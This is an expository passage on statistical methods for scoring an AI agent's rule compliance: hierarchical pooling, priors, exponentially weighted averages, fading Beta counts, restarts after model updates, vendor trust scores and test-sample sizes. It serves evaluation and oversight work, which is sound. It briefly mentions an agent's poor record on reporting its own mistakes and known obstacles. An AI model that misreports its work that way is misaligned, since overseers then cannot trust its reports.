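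The third used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, and each model attempted each task about ten times. Agents usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all, so a version that gives each task its own success rate, like the earlier model for tests that share a scenario, fitted the data better than one that gives tasks of the same kind a shared rate.

Luettgau and colleagues say their framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their demonstrations don't test this directly, because none compares small-sample estimates with a known true rate. Even GAIA, their low-data case, supplied 11,650 observations in total. There is good general reason to expect pooling to make the estimates more stable, though they could still be wrong.

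The settings also need checking before anyone copies them. In the first two demonstrations, the prior on the spread between domains is the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 (own arithmetic). Eight thousand answers were enough to outweigh this prior and separate coding from reasoning, but a compliance record with three tests of one rule and none of another couldn't do so. Its scores would look like the first row of the table.

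They also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would cause problems here. Under a uniform prior, the example agent's interval is 2.5% to 97.5% for the rule on threats of self-harm, which has no tests, and 89.8% to 96.5% for the rule on identity checks, which has 200. The second interval lies inside the first, so by this criterion the agent complies equally well with both rules.

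### A shared tendency to comply

A hierarchical model can also give each rule its own expected level. Atarmla (2026), in *Rule-State Inference (RSI)*, does this for tax rules, where an authority wants to know how well firms comply but has audited few of them. The model gives the whole population of firms a "compliance culture" *η*, which is zero on average and affects every rule. On a transformed scale such as log-odds, the compliance level *φ* for rule *i* follows

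*φ*ᵢ ~ Normal(*μ*ᵢ + *ρτ*ᵢ*η*, variance *τ*ᵢ²(1 − *ρ*²))

Here *μ*ᵢ is the expected level for that rule, and *τ*ᵢ is how far the actual level might plausibly differ from it. The levels for any two rules have a correlation of *ρ*². When *ρ* = 0, results on one rule don't affect the estimates for the others.

For an AI agent, *η* would be a general tendency to follow instructions. Suppose the expected level for threats of self-harm is 94.2%, *τ* is 1 and *ρ* is 0.7, so that any two rules have a correlation of about 0.5. If results on the tested rules show that the agent's general tendency is one standard deviation below average, the expected level falls to 89% (own arithmetic). This adjustment is sensible because poor results on other rules should make an evaluator more worried about an untested one.

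The model is still mostly a proposal. Atarmla plans to test it on five Togolese tax rules and 2,000 artificial firms, and describes the numerical results as forthcoming. The model uses the same correlation for every pair of rules, so it treats a rule on approval before refunds as no more closely related to one on approval before deletions than to one on threats of self-harm. It also assumes that data are missing by chance, although firms that evade tax have a reason to withhold evidence. Atarmla acknowledges this problem, which would also arise for AI agents if a company avoided testing the rules it expected its agent to fail.

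### What pooling can hide

With the Beta(9, 1) prior, the rule on threats of self-harm scores 90%, although no tester has ever seen the agent respond to such a threat. The score comes from the agent's behaviour with refunds, passwords and questions about whether it is human, but a reader who sees it in a column of scores will take it for a test result on self-harm. As with the uniform prior, the untested rule looks safer than the rule on reporting mistakes, so a company could improve its table by leaving its most worrying rules untested.

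Pooling can also hide the one rule that the agent breaks. If the agent failed all three tests of reporting its mistakes, a Beta(9, 1) prior would still put its compliance with that rule at 69%. If the other rules agreed so closely that the prior had a mean of 95% and counted as 100 tests, the estimate after the same three failures would be 92% (own arithmetic). The better the agent does on other rules, the harder it is to detect one that it breaks. Evaluators test rules separately to find such exceptions. For example, pooling across OpenAI's alignment evaluations of GPT-6.2 would have moved the models' worse result on reporting known obstacles towards the better average of the other results.

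Statisticians have argued over the same problem in hospital death rates. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, runs a website called Hospital Compare, which reports how many patients die within 30 days of a heart attack. Small hospitals treat so few heart attacks that their raw rates vary widely. Medicare therefore used a hierarchical model that adjusted for how ill the patients were and pulled each hospital's result towards the national average.

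There is a good case for using results on other rules. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) explains that hierarchical models help with multiple comparisons, the problem of finding extreme results by chance among many hospitals. They also allow for the tendency of extreme results to move back towards the average on repeat measurement.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, object to the model's prediction that a hospital with little data is average. They ask, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" and argue that the prediction is built into the model before the small hospitals' data are used. They conclude that it is a mistake. Many studies have found that patients are more likely to die at hospitals that treat few heart attacks, even after adjustment for how ill they were, and the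 paper's own data on 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals show the same pattern. Each small hospital has too few patients to show that its own estimate is wrong, but the combined data from all the small hospitals show that the estimates are wrong as a group.

The original model assumes that a hospital's death rate is unrelated to how many patients it treats. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* acknowledges this assumption and notes that the relationship is fairly weak for coronary bypass surgery. The model could still be misleading for treatments where the relationship is stronger.

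George and colleagues kept the pooling but made its target, the expected death rate, depend on the hospital's volume, nursing staff, trainee doctors and the heart procedures it can perform. They fitted their models to two years of records. To check the models against the next six months, they added up the predictions for individual hospitals and compared the totals with what had happened to matched groups of patients.

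The dispute led the US agency that runs Medicare to support a committee of statisticians. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), the committee recommended considering targets that vary with hospital characteristics such as volume.

As with a small hospital, a rule's lack of data may itself be a sign of worse results. Rules often have few tests because the situations they cover are rare or hard to stage. Developers have the same difficulty when they train the agent, so its compliance may well be lower in those situations. I know of no study that has measured this for AI agents, but evaluators could check it as George and colleagues did. Suppose 60 rules have three tests each and the pooled model predicts 94% compliance, or about 169 passes in 180 tests. If the agent passed only 150, its average compliance on these rules would be 83%.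 The model would overestimate compliance for the group, even though no single rule had enough tests to show it.

Whether to pool depends on which mistakes do more harm. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals of known quality and counted how often different methods classified them correctly. OR Manager (2016), a trade publication, gives figures from what appears to be the same study. For hospitals with few cases, hierarchical models, which pool data across hospitals, missed 90.6% of the low-quality ones, while models without pooling missed 65.3%. But 38.9% of the hospitals that the unpooled models classified as low-quality were average, compared with 5.3% for the hierarchical models.

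The study leans towards pooling, on the assumption that wrongly penalising an average hospital does more harm than missing a bad one. For a rule about self-harm, missing a fault is worse, because it could lead to a death, whereas a false alarm only means the company runs a few more tests. I would therefore use unpooled results to decide which rules to investigate, and pooled ones to forecast the number of violations across many rules.

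### Making pooling safer

One answer to the objection is to pool only similar rules. The example agent's rules on denying being an AI and reporting mistakes both concern honesty, so results on one might help estimate compliance with the other. But the two rules have only 15 tests between them, and the rule on threats of self-harm has no similar rule to pool with. With 200 rules, pooling in groups of ten or twenty could work much better.

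Software can propose groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) cluster prompts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and give each cluster its own success rate. Their method considers many possible numbers of clusters and gives most weight to those that fit the results best. They tested it on four sets of attacks against two small language models, with 25 runs of each prompt.

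Clustering reduced the average prediction error by between 4% and 73%. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent prompts. The clusters predicted results about as well as groups made by people, which suggests that an evaluator could use the method without labelling every prompt by hand.

The method has two drawbacks for compliance scores. It counts every cluster equally, so 40 refund prompts in one cluster and 2 deletion prompts in another would each have half the weight in the overall rate, regardless of how often customers make each request. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. "Report your own mistakes" and "report the customer's mistakes" are close in meaning, but one might be much harder for an agent to follow.

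*Predictors* are more flexible than fixed groups. The evaluator replaces the single centre *μ* with one that depends on what kind of rule it is:

*θ*ⱼ ~ Normal(*μ* + *β* × *x*ⱼ, *σ*)

Here *x*ⱼ might be 1 if the rule requires the agent to volunteer bad news about itself and 0 otherwise, and the model estimates *β* from all the rules. Suppose the agent's compliance averages 80% on rules of that kind and 95% on the rest. If the agent passed 2 of 3 tests on reporting mistakes, a prior worth ten tests would give an estimate of 77% with the predictor and 88% without it (own arithmetic). The predictor can also be how often the situation arises, which is the closest equivalent to a hospital's volume. However, the predictor has to be related to compliance, and the evaluator needs tested rules of each kind to estimate its effect.

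Widening the distribution of rule effects protects against the single broken rule. A larger *σ* helps, as the earlier table shows, but it weakens the pooling for every rule. A mixture can leave most rules alone. Suppose the evaluator gives each rule a 95% chance of being ordinary, with prior Beta(19, 1), and a 5% chance of being an exception that could have any rate. The results compare as follows (own arithmetic):

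| Record | Beta(19, 1) alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 95% | 93% |
| 2 in 3 | 91% | 88% |
| 0 in 3 | 83% | 23% |

One failure in three tests could be bad luck, so the mixture barely changes the score. Three failures would be extremely unlikely for an ordinary rule, so the rule is almost certainly an exception, and the model stops pulling its score towards those of the other rules. The 5% is an assumption, but an evaluator with hundreds of rules could estimate it. The mixture doesn't help with an untested exception, because it has no failures to distinguish it from an ordinary rule.

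For rules with little or no data, it helps to report the results under several priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this with a hierarchical model in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They use a set of plausible priors instead of a single one and report the resulting range of posteriors. The model treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent and pools results only within each domain, so Python results can inform an estimate for C++ but legal results can't. It then weights the parts by how often users need them.

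For the example agent, suppose each prior counts as ten tests, with prior means ranging from 70% to 95%. The posterior mean then ranges from 92.9% to 94.0% for identity checks, from 69% to 88% for reporting mistakes, and from 70% to 95% for threats of self-harm (own arithmetic). Identity checks have enough tests that the choice of prior makes little difference. For threats of self-harm, the range is the same as the range of prior means, so readers can see that it reflects only the evaluator's assumptions.

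Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also predict the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Under Beta(9, 1), the chance that the agent correctly handles all of the next ten threats of self-harm is only 47% (own arithmetic), even though its score is 90%. Their model assumes that each task doesn't depend on earlier ones. They say that agents with memory or tools need a different kind of model, so this one would suit isolated compliance tests better than an agent's everyday use.

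An evaluator should report the unpooled counts beside the pooled score, whichever model they choose. Stating how much of the score comes from the rule's own tests also helps. Under Beta(9, 1), that share is 95% for identity checks, 23% for reporting mistakes and zero for threats of self-harm (own arithmetic). For the self-harm rule, an evaluator can still use the pooled 90% to plan further tests, but should write "not tested" in a public table.

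### Asking a language model for the prior

When no similar rules have results, an evaluator could describe the rule to a language model and ask what compliance rate to expect. This takes little effort, but asking repeatedly and adding up the answers would narrow the prior without adding any tests. If each of twenty answers were Beta(9, 1), adding their counts would give a prior of Beta(180, 20). Its 95% range would run from 85% to 94%, compared with 66% to 99.7% for a single answer (own arithmetic).

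In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Gemini model how strongly each feature should affect the outcome in problems such as predicting house prices from small samples. The errors in the answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, rephrased requests and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and treating the answers as independent made the results overconfident.

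Compared with the best conventional prior, the models' guesses helped clearly on one of the four main benchmarks, helped slightly on two, and hurt on the fourth. On 18 further problems, they helped with six and hurt with four. The models' statements of uncertainty were also unreliable. When Zou and Liu used the data to set the guess's weight, a wrong guess did a quarter of the harm it did under one standard prior. Because this method needs data, it could limit the harm only slightly for the rule on reporting mistakes and not at all for the rule on threats of self-harm.

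## Giving recent tests more weight

The estimates so far give a verdict from last year the same weight as one from this morning, which is right only if the agent still behaves the same way. The company may have since replaced the agent's model, rewritten its prompt, added a tool or reworded the rule. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, an Amazon Web Services design for widening and narrowing an agent's permissions, warns that the same agent can be accurate on Monday and make things up on Tuesday after a prompt change or model update.

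The example agent failed its latest test of asking for approval and its latest test of reporting mistakes. If its behaviour hadn't changed, the one failure in 20 approval tests would be equally likely to come at any position, so it would come last 5% of the time. The one failure in three reporting tests would come last a third of the time, and both failures would come last only 1.7% of the time (own arithmetic). That is a good reason to ask whether the company changed something recently, but it is weak evidence of a decline, because people who look through test records for patterns often find one.

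### The exponentially weighted average

The usual way to favour recent tests is an *exponentially weighted average*, which needs only the current score and the latest verdict:

new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × latest verdict

The number *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how far one verdict moves the score. With *w* = 0.1, a score of 0.95 rises to 0.955 after a pass and falls to 0.855 after a violation.

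Each new test multiplies the weight of every older verdict by 1 − *w*. With *w* = 0.1, the three latest verdicts have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, starting with the newest. A verdict's weight halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 tests.

The same weights determine how much the score varies by luck. If the tests are independent and the true rate *p* stays constant, each verdict adds its squared weight times *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. After many tests the squared weights add up to

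*w*² × (1 + (1 − *w*)² + (1 − *w*)⁴ + …) = *w* / (2 − *w*)

An ordinary average of *n* tests has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Equating this with the score's variance gives an effective sample size of (2 − *w*)/*w*. For *w* = 0.1 that is 19, and at a true rate of 95% the score has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 19), or 5 percentage points. Further testing can't reduce this, so the score from the 200 identity checks is no more precise than an average of 19 equally weighted tests.

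A smaller *w* gives a steadier score that takes longer to register a change (own arithmetic):

| *w* | Half-life | Effective sample size | Standard deviation at a 95% rate | Tests needed to register 90% of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 tests | 99 | 2.2 points | 114 |
| 0.05 | 14 tests | 39 | 3.5 points | 45 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 tests | 19 | 5 points | 22 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 tests | 5.7 | 9.2 points | 7 |

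A *rolling window* is a simpler alternative that averages the last *N* verdicts equally. A window of 19 tests has the same variance as *w* = 0.1 and the same average verdict age of nine tests. But a violation counts in full for 19 tests and then disappears, so the score can rise by five points on an ordinary pass just because an old violation has left the window.

### The starting score is a hidden prior

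The formula needs an old score even for the first test, so someone has to choose a starting value. Starting at 1, which presumes that the agent complies until a test shows otherwise, works badly for the example agent. The score for asking for approval stays at 1 through 19 passes in a row, then drops to 0.90 with the violation in the latest test. The score for reporting mistakes also drops to 0.90 with a violation in the latest test, after only two passes. The rule on threats of self-harm, which nobody has tested, scores 1.00.

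After *n* tests, the starting score has a weight of (1 − *w*)^*n* in the result. It therefore acts as a prior, although the formula doesn't call it one. With *w* = 0.1 it supplies 12% of the score for a rule with 20 tests, 73% for a rule with three, and all of it for a rule with none. These are the scores under different starting values (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Weight of the starting score | Score, starting at 1 | Score, starting at 0.5 | Score with the starting value removed |
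|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | 12% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Never deny being an AI | 28% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Report its own mistakes | 73% | 90% | 54% | 63% |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | 100% | 100% | 50% | none |

To get the last column, an evaluator starts the score at zero and divides the final score by 1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*, the total weight of the real verdicts. This gives a raw rate in which recent tests count more. It separates the two tied rules and leaves the untested rule blank but, like any raw rate, gives 100% for twelve passes in twelve tests.

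A smaller *w* makes the starting score influence later scores for longer. With *w* = 0.02, the starting score would still have 67% of the weight after 20 tests (own arithmetic). An evaluator who lowers *w* to get a steadier score for identity checks will therefore make the scores for sparsely tested rules depend even more on the starting score.

The order of the verdicts also matters now. With a starting score of 1 and *w* = 0.1, one violation in 20 tests gives 0.90 if it comes last and 0.99 if it comes first. A violation leaves the score at 0.90 or below, whatever the earlier verdicts were. The score of an agent that complies 95% of the time will therefore drop to 90% or lower about once in every 20 tests, with no change in the agent's behaviour. A company that kept only the totals can't calculate the score. For the 188 passes in 200 identity checks, it could be anywhere from 28%, if the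 12 violations came last, to almost 100%, if they came first (own arithmetic).

### Letting the counts fade

A *discounted posterior* keeps the Beta distribution and lets its old counts fade. Before each update, the evaluator multiplies the accumulated passes and violations by a fading factor, then adds the new verdict. The prior stays at full strength, so without new tests the distribution returns to it. For a fading factor *r* and prior Beta(*a*₀, *b*₀), the first parameter follows

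new *a* = *a*₀ + *r* × (old *a* − *a*₀) + latest verdict

The second parameter works the same way, with 1 added for a violation and 0 for a pass.

With *r* = 0.9 and a uniform prior, the 19 straight passes for approval fade to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁸, or 8.65. The latest test, a violation, reduces that total to 7.78 and adds one violation, so the posterior is Beta(8.78, 2), with a mean of 81%. For reporting mistakes, with two passes and then a violation, the posterior is Beta(2.71, 2), with a mean of 58% (own arithmetic). The tied rules are now 23 points apart. Without fading, their means were 91% and 60%, so fading has lowered the score for approval by ten points and the score for reporting mistakes by only two. The second drop is smaller because even the oldest of the three verdicts has hardly faded.

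However long testing continues, the faded counts never total more than 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten tests. The weighted average uses the same relative weights but has an effective sample size of 19. The figures differ because ten is the sum of the weights when the latest verdict counts as one whole test, while 19 is the number of equally weighted tests whose average would vary as little. The faded average varies less than an average of ten whole tests because it spreads the total weight of ten over many more verdicts. Leaving out the prior, a distribution based on ten tests has a standard deviation of about 6.9 points at a rate of 95%, compared with only 5 for the faded average (own arithmetic). The posterior therefore overstates the uncertainty for an agent that hasn't changed. Some extra width is sensible for an agent that may have changed, but nothing in the method ensures that it is the right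 amount.

Giving recent results more weight comes from systems for rating strangers in online trade. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) converts good and bad ratings of a trader into a Beta distribution and adds a forgetting factor, because traders may change their behaviour. The paper traces the factor to Jøsang's 1998 doctoral thesis. A factor of 1 gives all ratings equal weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a trader gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. With no forgetting, the estimated chance of a good transaction falls to 50% only after the last bad rating. With a factor of 0.9, it drops below 50% after seven bad ratings and ends at 14% (own arithmetic).

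Jøsang and Ismail also show that faster forgetting makes long-run ratings less extreme, which is a serious limitation for compliance scores. With a fading factor of 0.9 and a uniform prior, an agent that never breaks a rule gets a posterior mean of at most 11/12, or 92%, and a 5% quantile of at most 76%. A company that wants to be 95% sure of more than 90% compliance could never approve the agent, however many tests it passed. The company would need a fading factor of at least about 0.964 (own arithmetic).

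ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, prove that, for fading factors of one half or more, the two parameters never add up to more than 2 + 1/(1 − *r*). They conclude that this can make strong certainty impossible. They also show that a low factor can make the estimate react sharply to a single result. After five successes followed by one failure, the estimate is 75% with no fading and just under 50% with a factor of 0.5.

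ElSalamouny and colleagues found no good basis in the literature for choosing the fading factor. One proposal was 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays constant, but it included no way to estimate *m*. They say that discounting the past is wrong if behaviour never changes. For behaviour that does change, they compare fading with a *hidden Markov model*, in which the agent switches between unobserved states that each have their own success rate. The fading method's accuracy depends heavily on how stable those states are.

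*BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses fading counts to choose which practice problems to give a language model during reinforcement learning. A model learns most from problems that it solves about half the time, and these change as it improves. BOTS keeps a Beta distribution for each problem and fades it by 10% at every training step. Each step can add 16 attempts at a problem, so the counts can reach 160 above the prior, compared with ten when each update adds a single test.

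In their experiment on mathematics with a small Qwen model, fading old results by 10% at each step let the model reach the best score of random problem selection in 72% of the training steps. Fading by 20% took 86% of the steps, but fading by 50% took 78%. With no fading, or with complete forgetting at each step, the model never reached that score during the run. The results average three training runs, so 10% is probably not the exact optimum. The experiment also measured how fast the model learned, not how close the estimates came to its true success rates. A model in training changes at every step, whereas a deployed agent may stay the same for months.

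### What happens when the agent changes

Suppose an agent passes 190 of 200 tests of a rule. An update then lowers its true pass rate to 70%, and it passes 7 of the next 10 tests. The table compares the resulting estimates with those for an agent whose rate stayed at 95% (own arithmetic). The figures are averages where the order of the verdicts matters or an exact count would be fractional.

| Method | Rate fell to 70% | Rate stayed at 95% |
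|---|---|---|
| Posterior from the full history | 93% | 95% |
| Rolling window of 50 tests | 90% | 95% |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.1 | 79% | 95% |
| Discounted posterior, *r* = 0.9 | 74% | 87.5% |
| Posterior restarted at the update | 67% | 87.5% |

The full-history posterior is the most misleading. Its 95% interval runs from about 90% to 96%, well above the true rate of 70%. If the agent kept passing 70% of its tests, that estimate would need 790 more tests to come within five points of the truth. The weighted average would need 16 on average, and the window 40 (own arithmetic).

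The average of 79% doesn't show how much the weighted average depends on the order of the test results. If the weighted average stood at 95% before the update, the same seven passes and three violations would bring it to 71% with the violations last and 85% with them first. The restarted posterior gives 67% in either order, and its 95% interval, from 39% to 89%, shows how little ten tests establish (own arithmetic).

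The methods that react quickly to a change are less accurate when nothing has changed. The discounted and restarted posteriors would underestimate a steady 95% compliance rate by 7.5 points, because the uniform prior still has a lot of weight. A later comparison of scores by their average squared error has to consider both cases, with and without a change.

A constant *w* is also an odd way to model how agents change. If a rule's true rate is near 95% and moves by a small random amount between tests, *w* = 0.1 is the best choice when the typical movement is about 2.3 points per test, or about 23 points over 100 tests (own arithmetic). An agent with a fixed model and a fixed prompt should drift far less than that. Its behaviour is more likely to change in steps, and the company knows when most of those steps happened because it made the changes itself.

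### Restarting at a known change

When the agent is known to have changed, the simplest option is to restart the posterior from the prior and keep the old record separately. This discards a lot of useful data if the new version behaves much like the old one. If testers run three tests of a rule per version, the estimate for that rule will never use more than three tests, even after ten versions.

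The evaluator can also carry over a fraction of the old counts. If the evaluator keeps 10% of the 190 passes and 10 violations, the old record counts as 20 tests. After the 7 passes in 10 tests, the posterior mean is then 84%, between the restarted estimate and the full-history one (own arithmetic). The evaluator might keep nearly all of the old counts after a spelling correction in the prompt, but very few of them after a change of model. A company that has been through several updates can base the fraction on how much the compliance rate for each rule changed after those updates.

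A single fraction for all rules will be wrong for some of them, as it would have been for the reporting of known obstacles in GPT-6.2. It may be better to keep the whole old record unless the new tests contradict it. Suppose the evaluator gives the update a 90% chance of having left the rate alone and a 10% chance of having changed it to an unknown value, with a uniform prior. The new tests then decide how much the old ones count (own arithmetic):

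| Tests since the update | Probability that the rate changed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passes in 10 | 2% | 95% |
| 7 in 10 | 40% | 83% |
| 14 in 20 | 85% | 72% |

Three violations in ten tests don't settle whether compliance has changed, because the old record was strong and the evaluator thought a change unlikely. After twenty tests at the same pass rate, the old record has little influence on the estimate. The 10% is a judgement, so an evaluator should try other values, especially after a large update.

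If a new version of the agent complies less often with most of the well-tested rules, it probably complies less often with the thinly tested ones too. A hierarchical model can account for this by adding a shared version effect to every rule's log-odds of compliance, plus a separate effect for each rule in each version to allow for exceptions.

Atarmla outlines a way to carry results forward in the tax model, where rules can change several times a year. The posterior from one period becomes the prior for the next, using a *Kalman filter*, which widens the distribution to allow for possible change and then updates it with new data. An evaluator could widen it a lot when the model changes and hardly at all between changes, which a fixed *w* can't do. When only one rule changes, the method can update the results with that rule's data and one pass over the other rules, without refitting the whole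 model. The sequential version, like the rest of the proposal, has not yet been tested numerically.

When the company rewords a rule but doesn't change the agent, the old transcripts still show how the agent behaves. Testers can have the judge grade them again under the new wording, as long as the new rule applies to the old situations. This costs much less than new runs, but it doesn't help when the model changes.

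### Fading by test or by date

A company may not know when the supplier of a hosted model adjusts it, or when customers start to behave differently. It can therefore make sense to gradually reduce the weight of older tests even between known updates, but the evaluator has to decide whether that weight should fall with each new test or with each day that passes.

With *w* = 0.1, a verdict loses half its weight after 6.6 further tests. That takes about a week for a rule tested every day and about 20 months for one tested every three months. Verdicts lose no weight between tests. The rules with the fewest tests therefore have the oldest evidence, and the score doesn't show how old it is.

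Fading by date fixes this, but it can lower an estimate even when nobody has seen a violation. Suppose the counts lose half their weight every 90 days, and a year ago the agent passed all twelve tests of the rule that it must never deny being an AI. Those tests now count as 0.7 of a test, and with a uniform prior the posterior mean has dropped from 93% to 63%. With Beta(9, 1), the prior based on other rules in the previous section, it drops only from 95% to 91% (own arithmetic). An evaluator who fades by date should therefore choose a realistic prior and publish the date of the last test, so that readers don't mistake a lack of recent tests for bad behaviour.

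BOTS reduces the weight of past evidence on every problem at each training step, whether or not the model attempted the problem, which amounts to discounting by date. After 22 steps without an attempt, 90% of a problem's evidence would be gone (own arithmetic). To compensate, Shen and colleagues add predicted results, based on how the model is doing on other problems and how two reference models did on this one. They found that a little of this predicted evidence helped early in training, but relying on it heavily made problem selection worse later. For an evaluator, this supports using results on other rules while a rule has no recent tests, then relying on the rule's own tests once they arrive.

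### Three scores that favour recent behaviour

*Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit* is software for controlling what agents may do. A tutorial for it, *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, describes a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that combines five exponentially weighted averages with *w* = 0.1. Each average covers a broad category rather than a single rule. Policy compliance and security posture each make up 25% of the total, output quality 20%, and resource efficiency and collaboration health 15% each.

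Microsoft's *reward_support.rs*, a version written in Rust, starts each dimension at 50 out of 100, so a new agent doesn't begin with a perfect score. It also stores the number of positive and negative signals, so a reader can see how much evidence there is. The trend label is less useful. The code labels a dimension "improving" or "degrading" if the latest signal moved its score by more than five points. Above a score of 50, a complete failure always moves it that far but a success never does, so the label can be "degrading" but never "improving" (own arithmetic).

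The compliance average combines violations of all policies, so an agent that often skips identity checks but never shares its prompt could have the same compliance score as one that never skips them but often shares its prompt. In the tutorial's version, each successful task also counts as a positive compliance signal, even if it tested no rule. An agent with perfect scores on everything else would score 750 overall (own arithmetic) even if its compliance average fell to zero, and Microsoft labels scores from 700 to 899 "trusted". Other parts of the toolkit can stop such an agent, for example by quarantining it after ten attempts to use capabilities it lacks. The code stores the policy's name with each signal, so a company could calculate a separate score for each rule from the same records.

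A separate component of the toolkit lowers an agent's trust score as time passes. In the tutorial's example, the agent loses two points per hour of inactivity. An agent with 800 points that nobody used from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, would drop to 680 (own arithmetic), which would move it from "trusted" to "standard" under the same labels.

The labels differ between implementations. A score of 450 is "standard" in the tutorial but "probationary" in the Rust code. The Rust code also averages the dimensions equally instead of using the tutorial's weights. The Rust package, *agentmesh 3.7.0*, is marked "Public Preview", so these details may change.

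AWS scores an agent from 0 to 100 over a rolling window of its last 50 actions. The score combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). These dimensions are broad too, and "compliance" means the quality of the agent's reasoning before it acts and whether it respects its guardrails. Safety has its own minimum, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure there. AWS describes no such minimum for compliance. An agent with zero on compliance and full marks on the rest would score 80, which is in the second-highest of four permission tiers (own arithmetic).

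The design handles an unknown agent better than a starting score of 1 does. Every agent begins in the lowest tier, whatever its test results, and moves up only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window, while demotion is immediate. A change to the prompt, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests before release, and one unauthorised tool call in the adversarial cases blocks the new version. AWS combines a rolling window with a check at each known change, which suits agents better than a window alone.

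A window of 50 actions can be far too short for a single rule. If a rule applies in 1% of actions, 61% of windows will contain no case of it (own arithmetic), and the scores from those windows would not measure compliance with that rule. A violation would also drop out of the window after 50 further actions, even if the rule had not applied again.

*A penalty that fades with time* is the main element of a proposal for hospital staff and organisations. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, check activity logs against rules from privacy law and add up the violations in each period. For every rule broken, they combine the number of records affected, the time between the first and last violation, and the number of data fields involved, then multiply the result by the rule's importance. The total goes into a running penalty:

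new penalty = old penalty × e^(−λ) + severity of this period's violations

score = 1 − tanh(new penalty)

Tanh converts the penalty, which has no upper limit, into a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a penalty keeps about 90% of its size from one period to the next, much like a score with *w* = 0.1. The method assesses each rule separately but publishes one score for each person or organisation. In the paper's example, a single low-impact violation lowers a perfect score to 0.553. Ten periods without another violation would raise it to about 0.83 with λ = 0.1 and almost to 1 with λ = 1 (own arithmetic).

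This score rises only with time without violations, not with compliant actions. Wu and Konstantinidis designed it this way so that nobody can hide a serious breach behind a lot of trivial good behaviour, which weighted averages allow. With *w* = 0.1, a company whose agent's score has just dropped from 1.00 to 0.90 could have it pass 22 easy tests and then publish a score of 0.99 (own arithmetic).

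But a score that ignores compliant actions doesn't measure how often a rule is broken. A clerk who breaks a rule once in ten actions gets the same penalty as one who breaks it once in ten thousand, if the violations are equally severe. For an AI agent, this would bring back the problem of the perfect starting score. The rule on threats of self-harm would add nothing to the penalty, because it has no tests and therefore no recorded violations. The evidence for the method is also limited to artificial hospital data, on which it ranked four invented cases in a plausible order of severity.

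## Choosing which rules to test next and when to stop

A company with a limited testing budget has to decide which rules to test next and when to stop testing each one. Both decisions depend on how many tests it takes to support a claim about compliance.

### How many tests a claim requires

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent follows a rule more than 95% of the time. An agent that complies exactly 95% of the time passes *n* tests in a row with probability 0.95^*n*, and a worse agent is even less likely to do so. At 59 tests this probability drops below 5%, so 59 passes without a violation support the claim with 95% confidence. For a required rate *R* and confidence *C*, the number is

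*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up

Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls this the success run theorem and says manufacturers commonly use it to choose sample sizes. Nuclear engineers also use 59 runs in their safety simulations (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*).

A violation raises the number. With one allowed, the company needs the probability of zero or one violations at a 95% rate to be at most 5%:

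0.95^*n* + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

These are the total tests required for 95% confidence (own arithmetic):

| Claimed compliance rate | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A uniform prior hardly changes the required numbers of tests. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) gives 92 tests for the 95% claim with one violation and 123 with two.

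The shortest plan is also the one a good agent is most likely to fail. An agent that complies 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, compared with a 76% chance of at most one violation in 93 tests and an 87% chance of at most two in 124 (own arithmetic). The company should choose the plan before testing starts.

Testing every rule to a 99% compliance standard would be expensive. Running 299 tests for each of 200 rules would cost about $110,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run (own arithmetic). All these numbers assume that the tests are independent.

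If an agent has no violations in *n* tests, its violation rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 approximates −ln(0.05). According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

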